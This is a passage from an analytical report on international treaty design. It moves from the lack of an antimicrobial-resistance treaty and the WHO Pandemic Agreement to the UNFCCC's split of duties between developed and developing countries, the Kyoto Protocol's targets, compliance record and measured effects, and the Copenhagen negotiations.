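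Antimicrobial resistance has no agreed measure like the tonnes of emissions that a climate treaty can count. It involves many combinations of microbe and drug, and the number of deaths comes from models. The 2019 baseline of 4.95 million deaths has a 95% uncertainty interval of about 3.6 to 6.6 million, which is much wider than the promised cut of 495,000. The estimate for 2021 is 240,000 below the baseline, nearly half of the cut that leaders promised three years later, though much of that difference may reflect revised methods and the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on other infections. Even the direction of the trend is easy to get wrong. Health Policy Watch wrote in May 2026 that deaths had risen more than six-fold over a decade, but CIDRAP cites estimates of more than a million deaths in every year since 1990.

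Better data could also make a country look worse, because a government that pays for more testing will find more resistance. *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2026), a statement by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, points out that weak laboratories leave the worst-affected places under-represented in global data. These problems are a serious obstacle to binding limits on deaths, but a poor argument against a framework convention, which could begin by obliging states to collect the missing data. Governments could also set targets for things that are easier to count, such as the share of antibiotics from the Access group.

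Another explanation is that major powers have shown little demand for a treaty. Governments repeatedly called for a plastics treaty in ministerial statements, but no large state seems to have campaigned in a comparable way for a treaty on resistance after the 2015 proposal. At the 2026 Assembly, China wanted a fair system for sharing technology, a dedicated source of finance and uniform standards for environmental monitoring, but Health Policy Watch does not report that it sought a treaty. This explanation fits the whole decade better than the others, but it is nearly circular because it doesn't explain why large states didn't want a treaty.

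One reason may be that a country keeps many of the benefits of its own restraint, unlike the countries in the ten-state example. A hospital that prevents infections protects its own patients first, so some measures are worth taking alone and governments have less need for a treaty. Free riding is a bigger problem for new antibiotics, because every country gains from a new drug no matter who paid to develop it. But a government can support research without a treaty, as Britain does by paying companies a subscription for antibiotics regardless of how much doctors prescribe them. The drug industry can lobby for such schemes country by country.

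Governments have been negotiating over the Pandemic Agreement at WHO since 2021, and a resistance treaty would have needed many of the same diplomats and health ministries. That may well explain why nobody opened a second negotiation in those years, but it can't explain why governments chose a declaration in 2016, five years before those talks began.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its annex

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, on 20 May 2025. It deals with resistance mainly in its article on prevention, which includes addressing the risks from drug-resistant pathogens among national measures against pandemics. Those duties depend on each country's resources and circumstances. The Agreement sets no limits on antimicrobial use and no target for deaths from resistance, so it contains little of what proposals for a resistance treaty had called for.

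The WHO Pandemic Agreement also does not bind any state yet. States cannot begin to ratify it until they have agreed an annex on sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, as well as the vaccines and other products that result. On 22 May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish the annex. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two models states discussed in July. Under the African countries' model, a state that supplies samples would keep control of them and of the raw data, and users would take on binding obligations early. The European Union's model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with more flexible access. Both include legally binding contracts and a laboratory network coordinated by WHO.

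The contracts are among the hardest points to settle. In December 2025, more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that would tie access to enforceable duties to share benefits. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that strict terms from the earliest stage of research could slow that research and drive companies to avoid the system. In September, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to *WHO* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account by the campaign group Third World Network. In November, they reaffirmed their aim to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027.

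States can ratify a framework convention before anyone has written its protocols, but the negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement made ratification wait for the annex. Developing countries kept their bargaining power, since no state can join the treaty until there is a settlement on benefits. But as a result, the Agreement has no parties more than 18 months after its adoption.

### Would a weak treaty have done better?

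Declarations have been quicker, and the 2024 targets applied to every UN member as soon as leaders approved them. Leaders might have refused to put those numbers in a binding text, or insisted on a long negotiation first. National plans have also spread almost everywhere. According to a draft of the 2024 declaration, 178 countries had one, although only 52% of countries had a working body to coordinate the sectors involved. The spread of plans is not due to the declarations alone, because WHO's 2015 action plan had already asked countries to write them.

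A framework convention would have given governments fixed dates and a duty to report. Fletcher (2026), in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting*, calls the December 2026 meeting in Abuja "long-delayed" and describes budget cuts at the UN bodies that lead the work. In the draft text for that meeting, governments would recommit to goals they had already accepted in 2024. The next UN high-level meeting is planned for 2029, a year before most of the targets are due. A conference of the parties (COP) would normally have met every year or two, and it could have adopted a protocol on antimicrobial use on farms or research funding once enough states were ready. Governments have already set up this kind of system for a health problem through WHO's tobacco convention.

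It is less certain that a weak treaty would have brought in more money. If its funding clause had been as vague as the declarations, health ministries would have had little more to support their requests to finance ministries. A treaty like the one Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues proposed would have required national plans, reviews and a scientific panel, and governments now have versions of all three. A binding duty to pay for access and new drugs would have added the most, but it was also the duty rich countries were least likely to accept in a first treaty.

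## Dividing duties between developed and developing countries

In the UNFCCC of 1992, every party agreed to report on its emissions, developed countries agreed to act first, and the richest of them accepted a binding duty to help pay for action by developing countries. Nearly every state joined on those terms. But governments divided the duties using fixed lists of countries, and they have argued about the lists ever since.

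### What the climate convention required of whom

Article 4.1 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change sets out duties for every party. Each must publish an inventory of its emissions, and must publish and carry out a programme of measures to limit climate change and adapt to it. These duties are binding, but a party may take its own priorities and circumstances into account, so it largely decides how much to do.

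Under Article 3.1 of the UNFCCC (United Nations, 1992), developed countries "should take the lead". Article 4.2 adds duties for the countries listed in Annex I, which were the 24 members of the OECD, a group of industrialised economies, along with the European Economic Community and 11 former communist countries. They had to adopt policies to limit their emissions and aim to return them to 1990 levels by 2000. The negotiators made even this aim less clear by splitting the date and the level between two paragraphs. The first mentions a return to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade, and the second refers to "the aim of returning" to 1990 levels. Depledge (2019), in *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*, reports broad agreement that the two paragraphs together amount to a soft target that is not legally binding.

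A second list, Annex II, named the parties that had to pay. It left out the former communist countries.

| Group in 1992 | Duty on emissions | First report due | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD members (Annexes I and II) | Limit emissions and aim for 1990 levels by 2000 | Within six months | Must pay |
| Former communist countries (Annex I only) | The same, with some flexibility, such as a different base year | Within six months | No duty to pay |
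| Developing countries (no list) | A programme of measures, with no target | Within three years of joining or of funds becoming available | Can receive |
| Least developed countries | A programme of measures, with no target | When they choose | Can receive, with special attention to their needs |

Under Article 4.7 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend" on whether developed countries provide the money and technology they promised.

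As a group, the Annex I countries achieved their aim, with emissions in 2000 more than 6% below the 1990 level. But Depledge attributes this to the economic collapse of the former communist countries, which outweighed rising emissions in many other Annex I countries. Developing countries could fairly argue that much of the rich world had not taken the lead.

### Reasons for unequal duties, and objections to them

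Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, all states have a duty to act, but what each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its means. According to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*, developing countries refused binding limits at the first COP, in Berlin in 1995. They argued that developed countries had caused the problem, that developing countries were less able to pay for cuts, and that their priority was to escape poverty.

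The argument from past emissions rests on the fact that carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a country's contribution to warming depends on everything it has emitted. A common objection is that most of the people responsible are dead and few of them knew they were doing harm, but their descendants still have the wealth that came from burning coal and oil, which is a reason for them to pay even if they are not to blame. Ignorance also excuses a smaller share of total emissions each year. The UN's climate science panel estimated that 42% of the carbon dioxide people emitted between 1850 and 2019 came from 1990 onwards, when governments knew of the risk. A growing part of those recent emissions came from developing countries, however, so the argument increasingly applies to them as well. The Convention leaves the matter open. Its preamble states that developed countries produced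 the largest share of past and current emissions but, as Depledge points out, does not link this to anyone's duties.

Dividing duties by ability to pay avoids the question of blame. The same sum is a much smaller sacrifice for Switzerland than for Malawi. But incomes change, so this principle supports a sliding scale or regular reassessment better than a permanent list of which countries owe more. It also doesn't require rich countries to make all the cuts themselves. Avoiding a tonne of emissions often costs less in a country that is still building its power stations, so it may be cheaper for a rich country to pay a poorer one to build cleaner power stations than to make the same cuts at home.

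The preamble accepts that developing countries' energy use "will need to grow". In 1992 that nearly always meant burning more coal, oil and gas, so a limit on emissions looked like a limit on development. The objection to this argument is that people need electricity, which doesn't have to come from coal. Cheap solar and wind power have made the objection much stronger since then, though less so for steel and cement. Poor people in hot countries also tend to suffer most from warming, wherever the emissions come from.

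The three arguments apply to different countries, so a single list could not reflect all of them. Ukraine emitted a great deal in the past but is fairly poor. Qatar is very rich but has few people and small total past emissions.

### From a principle to two classes of state

Negotiators sorted countries by OECD membership rather than by income, past emissions or emissions per person. Depledge explains that they chose this criterion because it was simple and spared them from judging whether each country counted as developed. Nobody defined "developing country", so in practice the term came to cover every party outside Annex I. The treaty also has no rule for moving a country into Annex I as it grows richer or emits more.

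The lists soon went out of date. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but neither joined Annex I. Singapore now has a higher income per person than most Annex I countries, and Qatar has some of the highest emissions per person in the world. Both have the same status under the Convention as Bolivia, while Ukraine and Belarus are in Annex I. China matters far more for the climate than any of these. Its share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels has risen from about a tenth in 1990 to nearly a third, and its emissions per person now exceed the European Union's.

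In *Global Climate Change*, a report for the US Congress, Morrissey (1996) put the OECD countries' share of greenhouse gas emissions at about three-quarters. That looks too high, but Annex I as a whole produced roughly two-thirds of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990. It now produces about a third. If a group that produces two-thirds of emissions cuts its own by 10%, emissions elsewhere have to grow by 20% to cancel the cut, but if its share is a third, 5% growth elsewhere is enough.

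In practice, changing a country's status required the agreement of that country and all the others. The treaty's review of the lists required the consent of any country it would move, and a party can reject a change to an annex for itself. A three-quarters vote could have adopted a change, but the parties have avoided voting. In 1998, Argentina and Kazakhstan offered to take on emission targets. According to *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* (Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa, 2012), other developing countries stopped them because they feared a precedent that would lead to targets for themselves. Kazakhstan later used another clause to declare itself bound by the Convention's Annex I commitments without being on the list. *The road less travelled* (Depledge, 2009) attributes the mixed record of attempts to change status to burdensome procedures as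 well as contentious politics.

The changes that passed were easy ones, mainly adding EU members and associates. Turkey had more trouble getting off the lists. As an OECD member it was on both, and it refused to join the Convention until the parties agreed in 2001 to remove it from Annex II, the list of countries that must provide funding. In 2018 it asked to leave Annex I as well, without success.

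The annexes may have deepened the disagreement between rich and poor countries as well as reflecting it. Castro and colleagues recorded which countries spoke in support of which others in the talks from December 2007 to December 2009. By comparing otherwise similar countries, they found that the annexes affected whom a country supported. Castro and Kammerer (2021), in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, extended the test to 58,461 exchanges between pairs of countries or coalitions from 1995 to 2013. After controlling for income, emissions, trade, region and many other factors, they found that two countries in the same group were still 7 to 27% more likely to have a cooperative exchange than two in different groups, depending on the group and the subject.

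Developing countries cooperated most on cutting emissions, and their cooperation did not grow steadily over time. Castro and Kammerer conclude that these countries were defending a valuable exemption, and that a shared identity had little to do with their cooperation. A possible weakness in the study is that developing countries had already been negotiating together since 1964 as the Group of 77, which has almost the same members as the non-Annex I group. When Castro and Kammerer accounted for this, the effect of the annexes was weaker but did not disappear.

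### From the Berlin Mandate to Paris

The Convention required its first COP to review whether Annex I countries' duties were adequate. The parties met in Berlin in spring 1995, about a year after the Convention entered into force, and concluded that these duties were inadequate. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, opened talks on a protocol that would set numerical limits for Annex I countries, for dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. The talks would "not introduce any new commitments" for countries outside Annex I, though developing countries reaffirmed their existing ones.

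The review clause in this weak first treaty worked quickly, but only for the Annex I countries. The mandate made sense as the first step in a sequence, in which rich countries would act and others would follow. But it set no date, income level or emission level at which the others would have to start. Morrissey records complaints in the United States that there was no provision for developing countries to move into Annex I as their economies and emissions grew. The Senate soon took up this objection. US officials defended the unequal duties as a way to draw developing countries into reporting, though one also spoke of a developing country's "graduation to compliance". The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 followed the mandate and set binding targets for the Annex I countries alone.

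A second review was due by the end of 1998 but has never taken place. Developing countries wanted it to examine whether Annex I countries had carried out their commitments, while developed countries wanted it to examine the gap between those commitments and the Convention's objective, which would have raised the question of who else should act. The item stayed on the provisional agendas of successive COPs, with no agreement on how to deal with it. In *The Opposite of Learning*, Depledge (2006) argued that the climate regime was ossifying, meaning that it could no longer absorb new information or build trust between negotiators. She named the institutional divide between North and South as one cause.

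Governments began to bypass the annex lists at Copenhagen in 2009 and Cancún in 2010, when both developed and developing countries made voluntary pledges. Depledge counts 57 developing countries, plus the African Group as a bloc, that offered some action on their emissions. The Paris Agreement of 2015 then dropped the annexes. It still refers to developed and developing countries but doesn't define either, and each party writes its own nationally determined contribution (NDC). Lawyers call this self-differentiation, because each state decides what it should do given its responsibilities and means. Under the agreement, developed countries should still lead by setting targets that cover their whole economies.

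The Paris Agreement also added the phrase "in the light of different national circumstances" to the old principle. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice found that this phrase leaves the core of the principle unchanged, but that a state's status as developed or developing is not fixed. This finding removes much of the legal basis for a permanent exemption. However, it does not specify when a particular country has changed status, and under the Paris Agreement each country still decides what to offer.

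### The dispute over finance

The two classes have lasted longest in finance. In 1992, developing countries wanted a promise to cover all their extra costs, and donors did not want to make an open-ended commitment. As a compromise, Annex II countries promised to pay the "agreed full incremental costs" of measures in developing countries. Suppose a coal plant would cost $100 million and a wind farm with the same output $130 million. The incremental cost is the extra $30 million, and the country pays the other $100 million because it needed the electricity anyway. "Agreed" means that the fund has to approve the project first. The money was also supposed to be "new and additional", so that donors would not relabel their existing aid. For adaptation, such as sea walls, donors promised only to "assist" with costs, and only for especially vulnerable countries.

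These commitments included no total, so for 17 years it was hard to tell whether donors had met them. At Copenhagen, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 from public and private sources. By the OECD's count, they reached $83 billion that year and passed $100 billion only in 2022. Aid groups consider even those figures too high because they include loans at face value, although borrowers have to repay them.

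In Baku in November 2024, the parties set the next climate finance goal at no less than $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries had asked for far more, and India objected right after the chair declared the decision adopted. The decision also calls on "all actors" to work towards $1.3 trillion a year, but makes nobody responsible for reaching it. The $300 billion goal is not adjusted for inflation, so if prices rise by an average of 2.5% a year, it will buy in 2035 what about $230 billion bought in 2024.

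Governments disagreed just as much over who should pay. The EU and the United States wanted contributions from countries such as China and the Gulf states, which were developing countries in 1992 and so had no duty to pay. Under the compromise, developed countries would "take the lead" and developing countries could contribute voluntarily without changing their status. Money they provide through development banks can count towards the goal. The compromise avoided a new list of donors but left no way to tell how much of the $300 billion any one country owes. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that finance, equity and historical responsibility still divided governments when the 2026 climate conference ended without an overall agreement.

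### Montreal's grace period and tobacco's common duties

The Montreal Protocol also divides countries into two groups, but this division has caused much less trouble. The ten extra years were for developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. In 1990 the parties decided to create a fund to pay these countries' agreed incremental costs of complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Donor and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's governing committee. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had approved the fund.

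The Montreal Protocol's country groups have been about as rigid as the climate annexes. South Korea, Singapore and Qatar still count as developing countries under the Protocol, and Qatar is in a group with even later deadlines for HFCs. This rigidity has done less harm because developing countries have limits too, so a country's place in that group delays its duties but doesn't remove them. Castro and Kammerer note that scholars widely credit the Protocol's success to this combination of extra time, help and real obligations.

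But duties were also much easier to divide for the ozone problem. A few industries made the chemicals, substitutes were on the way, and the ozone fund has typically needed a few hundred million dollars a year, roughly a thousandth of the annual climate finance goal set in 2024. A ten-year delay for coal and oil would have been far harder to negotiate in 1992, when nobody could promise an affordable replacement in that time.

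The tobacco convention gives rich and poor parties largely the same duties and the same number of years to meet them, and financial help is mostly voluntary. This is workable because a government that requires warnings on cigarette packets mainly protects its own people, and printing them costs it very little. Countries find it much harder to agree on common duties when each bears the cost of its own measures but most of the benefit goes to others.

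### Wide participation and later tightening

A climate treaty that included nearly every state almost certainly needed some division of duties. Developing countries refused binding limits in 1995, and the largest of them could have stayed out of any treaty that imposed such limits. Because they took part, governments that had never measured their emissions began to report them. Yet in the ten-state example, a party with no duty to cut would be in much the same position as an outsider. Unlike an outsider, it could also help block any change to its own exemption at the COP.

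The division obstructed tightening, as Argentina and Kazakhstan found, but it was not the only obstacle. Many rich countries let their emissions rise through the 1990s and were late with the money they had promised, which gave others a good reason to wait. China and India would probably have resisted limits in those years even without the annexes. The annexes seem to have done the most damage among countries that might have acted sooner, such as South Korea or Argentina, because they tied any change in one country's duties to the interests of more than a hundred others.

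Gilligan argues that different duties need not weaken a treaty, assuming that even the dirtiest state accepts some limit. The Montreal Protocol met this condition by delaying developing countries' limits for ten years, but the climate annexes gave those countries no limits at all. The Berlin Mandate could have named an income or emission level at which their limits would begin, though China and India might well have refused to accept future limits before rich countries had made any cuts.

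## Binding emission targets from Kyoto to Copenhagen

The Kyoto Protocol set a numerical emission limit for each industrialised country and a deadline for meeting it, which the climate convention had not done. Diplomats call this design "targets and timetables". Governments adopted the Protocol on 11 December 1997, under the Berlin Mandate's rule that only Annex I countries would take on new limits. Twelve years later, in Copenhagen, they failed to agree on a successor and settled for voluntary pledges.

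### How the limits worked

The Protocol listed limits for 38 countries and the European Union. The UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol* puts the average at 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The EU had to cut by 8%, the United States by 7%, and Japan and Canada by 6%. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8% more. Negotiators set these numbers by bargaining rather than by a formula. One conference draft in the UNFCCC archive covers three gases and has a 5% cut for 2006 to 2010, while another UNFCCC draft has a 6% cut for 2008 to 2012. The 15 countries then in the EU pooled their limits and redivided them, so Germany had to cut by 21% but Spain could emit 15% more.

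Each limit was a total for the whole five-year period. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted an 8% cut received an allowance of 5 × 92, or 460 million tonnes. It could go over 92 million in a cold year and make up the difference later. The allowance covered carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and three kinds of industrial gas. To add these together, governments converted each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a century, so a tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This let a country start with whichever gas was cheapest to cut.

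A country could also pay for cuts elsewhere in three ways. Under emissions trading, it bought unused allowances from another country with an emission limit. Under joint implementation, it earned credits from a project in another country with a limit, and the host country's allowance fell by the same amount. The Clean Development Mechanism issued credits for projects in developing countries. These credits raised the total industrialised countries could emit, because the host country had no allowance to give up. If investors would have built a Chinese wind farm anyway, its credits let a European country emit more without any extra cut in China.

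The rules on forests gave governments further leeway. In *The Kyoto Protocol was not a failure* (2024), Trio, a former head of environmental campaign groups, explains that governments could choose in the first period whether to count the management of their existing forests. A country could therefore claim credit for its forests if they were absorbing carbon and leave them out if they were losing it.

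### Ratification without the United States

On 25 July 1997, before the Kyoto conference began, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any agreement that set new limits for Annex I countries unless it also set scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy. The vote had no legal force, but a US president needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and the Berlin Mandate had ruled out new limits for developing countries.

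The opposition was somewhat weaker than the unanimous vote suggests. Some senators who wanted a climate treaty, such as John Kerry, also voted for the resolution because they thought fairly modest duties for developing countries would satisfy it. Still, President Clinton's government signed the Protocol in 1998 but, as EBSCO recounts, never submitted it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

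Without the United States, the Protocol could enter into force only if it still met two thresholds. At least 55 parties to the Convention had to ratify it, and they had to include Annex I countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The emissions table printed with the UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol* lists the United States at 36.1%, Russia at 17.4%, Japan at 8.5% and Australia at 2.1%. The countries other than the United States therefore accounted for 63.9%. Without Russia, they could reach only 46.5%, so Russia could now block the treaty alone. Japan could block it if Australia also stayed out.

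A threshold of this kind protects early ratifiers from having to act alone, but it gives bargaining power to whoever ratifies last. In 2001 the other governments nearly doubled the forest credits that Russia could claim. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said that this would speed up ratification. According to the United Nations treaty record, Russia ratified on 18 November 2004, and the Protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005. It required industrialised countries to have made "demonstrable progress" by that same year.

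### The penalty and Canada's withdrawal

According to the UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*, a country that exceeded its allowance had 100 days after experts reviewed its final inventory to buy enough units to cover the excess. If it was still over, the enforcement branch of a compliance committee had to declare it in breach, demand a plan for returning to compliance and stop it from selling allowances. The country also had to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period.

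A country that ended the first period 10 million tonnes over its limit would lose 13 million tonnes from its next allowance. This is much like borrowing the 10 million tonnes at 30% interest over five years, or about 5.4% a year. If the country put off the whole debt for another period at the same rate, it would owe 16.9 million tonnes.

But the 13 million tonnes would be deducted from an allowance that did not yet exist. Setting limits for a new period required amending the Protocol, and no country's limit could change without its written consent. A government that expected the deduction could insist on a limit 13 million tonnes higher or refuse a new limit. It could also leave the Protocol with a year's notice.

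The penalty had a weak legal basis too. Article 18 of the Protocol requires an amendment to make the consequences of a breach binding, but the parties adopted the compliance rules as an ordinary decision. Saudi Arabia proposed such an amendment, which is mentioned in the UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005). The parties considered it until 2012 and then closed the matter without adopting it, according to the UNFCCC.

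The committee had more success with reporting. It suspended Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine from trading because of faults in their emission inventories, and reinstated them once they had fixed the faults. All three had surplus allowances to sell, so the suspension cost them money. A ban on selling has much less effect on a country that has exceeded its limit, because that country has no surplus to sell.

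Canada showed that a government could easily avoid the penalty by withdrawing. It ratified in December 2002 and promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. The government announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and its environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of buying enough units to comply at about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the first period ended, so the committee never had a case to decide. Canadian ministers defended the decision largely by pointing to the US refusal to ratify, according to Climate Home News' *Why it's wrong to label the Kyoto Protocol a disaster*.

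### Full compliance and surplus allowances

All the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their obligations. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) uses the final emissions data for the 36 countries that took part fully. Only nine emitted more than their limits: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was about 1% of the 36 countries' yearly emissions, and they covered it by buying emission units.

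Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than they were entitled to. Shishlov and colleagues attribute up to 2.2 billion of this to "hot air", the surplus allowances of former communist countries whose industries had collapsed after 1990. Russia, for example, was already emitting about a third less than its limit before the first period began, so it could meet the limit without any climate policy and have allowances left over. The negotiators knew this in 1997. The generous limit was one of the concessions that secured Russia's membership, and the US government had expected to buy much of the surplus.

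Shishlov and colleagues also estimate that the group's surplus would have been about 1 billion tonnes a year smaller if the United States and Canada had taken part. They found that the group would still have met its combined limit if those two countries had taken part or if there had been no hot air. With both changes, it would have exceeded the limit, because the two reductions of 1 billion and 2.2 billion tonnes add up to more than the surplus of 2.4 billion.

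Compliance therefore shows that countries stayed within their allowances, but not that the treaty reduced emissions. Measuring the treaty's effect requires an estimate of what each country would have emitted without it.

### Estimates of Kyoto's effect

Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, compared the average emissions of 40 countries in 1997–2000 and 2004–2007. Emissions per person rose by about 20% in countries without Kyoto limits and by 4% in countries with them. This simple comparison is unreliable, because governments that already expected slow growth in emissions may have been readier to accept a limit. To correct for this, they used factors meant to predict whether a country would accept a limit without themselves affecting emissions, mainly membership of the International Criminal Court and earlier population growth. They reasoned that governments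 that favour multilateral treaties tended to join both the Court and Kyoto. They estimate that a Kyoto limit reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%.

Aichele and Felbermayr then looked at each country's carbon footprint, which is its domestic emissions plus those from making its imports, minus those from making its exports. The footprints did not fall. Net imports of carbon rose by about 14 percentage points relative to domestic emissions, which suggests that production had moved to countries without emission limits, an effect economists call carbon leakage. They conclude that the Protocol had "at best no effect" on world emissions.

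That conclusion is stronger than Aichele and Felbermayr's evidence. Their central estimate is that footprints rose by 6%, but the uncertainty is too large to rule out a small fall. They cite a modelling study that put leakage at between 15% and 25%, and at that rate a 7% domestic cut would still have produced a net cut of 5 to 6%. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just as most countries were preparing to ratify Kyoto, so part of the rise in imported carbon probably had nothing to do with climate policy. Leaving China out of the sample did not change the pattern, but the other countries still imported Chinese goods. The data also stop in 2007, a year before the limits began to apply. When Aichele and Felbermayr left out all eight former communist countries, the cut in domestic emissions disappeared and footprints rose by about 12%.

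Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, think the 7% is an illusion. Comparing changes in emissions between countries with and without limits works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the treaty. But emissions in the Western countries that later accepted limits had been fairly flat for years before 1997, while in most other countries they had been rising. The gap was already growing, so in a simple comparison its continued growth looks like an effect of Kyoto.

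Almer and Winkler instead built a separate counterfactual for each of 15 Western countries. For Canada, they took a weighted average of places without emission limits, choosing the weights so that the average tracked Canada's emissions as closely as possible before ratification. The gap between Canada and this "synthetic Canada" after ratification is the estimated effect. They did this once with other countries and once with US states, which resemble Western Europe and Canada more closely. Across all 15 countries up to 2010, they found only one statistically significant cut, of 12% in Belgium in 2005. Significant increases were much more common. The published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), reports "very little evidence" of an effect.

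This method can easily miss a modest effect. Almer and Winkler ran the same calculation on 19 places without emission limits, where the true effect should be zero, and counted a country's result as significant only if it stood out from all 19. Portugal's emissions in 2006 were 17% below those of its synthetic match and still failed the test. The test would usually miss a real cut of 7% in a single country. Some of the matches also look poor. By 2010 Norway's emissions were an implausible 77 points above those of its match, which was built from US states, on a scale where emissions around ratification equal 100. Cheap shale gas was replacing coal in many US states by then, which made them a less suitable comparison. But weak tests can't explain why so many of the estimates point to higher emissions.

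Maamoun (2019) used a related method that estimates one average effect for all the countries with limits, and found that their emissions were about 7% lower than they would have been without Kyoto. She argues in an interview with Climate Foresight, *Yes, it was a success*, that studies of single countries miss the effect because the Protocol was a collective agreement. A simpler reason may be that averaging over many countries cancels out much of the noise, which makes a small effect visible. Winkler is unconvinced, and says in Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?* that the group seems to have met its combined target more by coincidence and that the targets were not ambitious enough.

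Two other studies found reductions, but neither settles the dispute. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso (2015), in *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, compared emission changes in 170 countries from 1992 to 2009 and also found a reduction of about 7%. They matched similar countries before comparing them, but Almer and Winkler include this study in their criticism. Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026), in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, put the reduction at about 9%. Their method accounts for different ratification years, but it counts ratification by any country, including the many developing countries without emission limits, so it cannot isolate the effect of binding targets.

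The evidence probably favours a small cut in domestic emissions, partly offset through trade. Even the full 7% cut would have lowered the world total by less than 3%, because by Trio's count, countries with limits produced 38% of global emissions in 1997. *A quarter of a century on, what did the Kyoto Protocol achieve?* (The National, 2022) reports that China's carbon dioxide emissions grew from 3.57 billion tonnes in 1997 to 5.88 billion in 2005 and about 11.5 billion in 2021.

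### Two tracks to Copenhagen

The first limits expired at the end of 2012, and the Protocol required talks on the next ones to begin by 2005. Kyoto's parties opened these talks in Montreal that year, but the talks covered only the industrialised countries that had ratified, which excluded the United States. In Bali in December 2007, governments added a second set of talks under the Convention, whose parties included the United States and every large developing country. Both sets of talks were due to finish in Copenhagen in December 2009.

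Splitting the talks into two tracks let every country take part, but it also gave countries a reason to wait for one another. Japan and the EU did not want to name new Kyoto limits until they knew what the United States and China would do on the other track. Developing countries did not want to discuss their own actions until rich countries had committed to a second Kyoto period.

| Group | Legal form it wanted | Main offer or demand |
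|---|---|---|
| European Union | One binding treaty for all, keeping Kyoto's main rules | 20% below 1990 by 2020, or 30% if others made similar efforts |
| United States | No part in Kyoto, and the same legal form for itself and China | About 17% below 2005 by 2020, with international checks on China's actions |
| Japan, Russia and Canada | A single new agreement in place of Kyoto | Limits only if all major emitters took part |
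| China and India | A second Kyoto period, with no binding limits for themselves | Lower emissions per unit of output by 2020: 40–45% below 2005 for China, 20–25% for India |
| Small island states | A second Kyoto period and a new binding treaty beside it | Warming of no more than 1.5°C |

The offers were hard to compare. The US figure was close to the EU's, but it amounted to only about 4% below 1990 levels because US emissions had risen between 1990 and its base year of 2005. China offered to cut emissions per unit of output. If its economy grew by 8% a year from 2005 to 2020, it would be 3.17 times as large, and total emissions could rise by about three-quarters even with a 45% cut in emissions per unit.

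When more than 100 heads of state and government arrived in the second week, the negotiators still had long drafts full of disputed wording. Many developing countries had lost trust in Denmark, which held the presidency, after a newspaper published a draft that the Danes had prepared with a small group. On 18 December, the last scheduled day, leaders and ministers from fewer than 30 countries tried to write a short text. President Obama settled the last points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The main one was how far other countries could examine what developing countries were doing, and the five leaders agreed on "international consultations and analysis" that would respect national sovereignty. The final text dropped an earlier draft's goal of halving world emissions by 2050, and several people who were in the room blamed China.

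Obama announced the deal to reporters and flew home before the other delegations had debated it. In an overnight meeting, Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan objected, some to its weakness and some to the way a few countries had written it. Since the COP worked by consensus, these objections prevented adoption. On the morning of 19 December the conference only "took note" of the Copenhagen Accord, acknowledging the text without approving it. Countries that wanted to be associated with the accord had to write to the secretariat.

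The Copenhagen Accord recognised the scientific view that warming should stay below 2°C and promised $100 billion a year in climate finance. By the end of January 2010, developed countries were to submit emission targets for 2020, and developing countries were to submit actions. Under this design, called pledge and review, each state sets its own target without having to negotiate it, and the parties examine the results together.

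Countries that produced more than 80% of the world's emissions, a far larger share than Kyoto had ever covered, soon made pledges. In late 2010 the UN Environment Programme estimated that even if every country kept its pledge in full, emissions in 2020 would be at least 5 billion tonnes above a path likely to hold warming below 2°C. At Cancún that December, the COP adopted the main parts of the Accord as formal decisions. Bolivia still objected, but the chair ruled that one country could not veto a consensus.

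### The second Kyoto period

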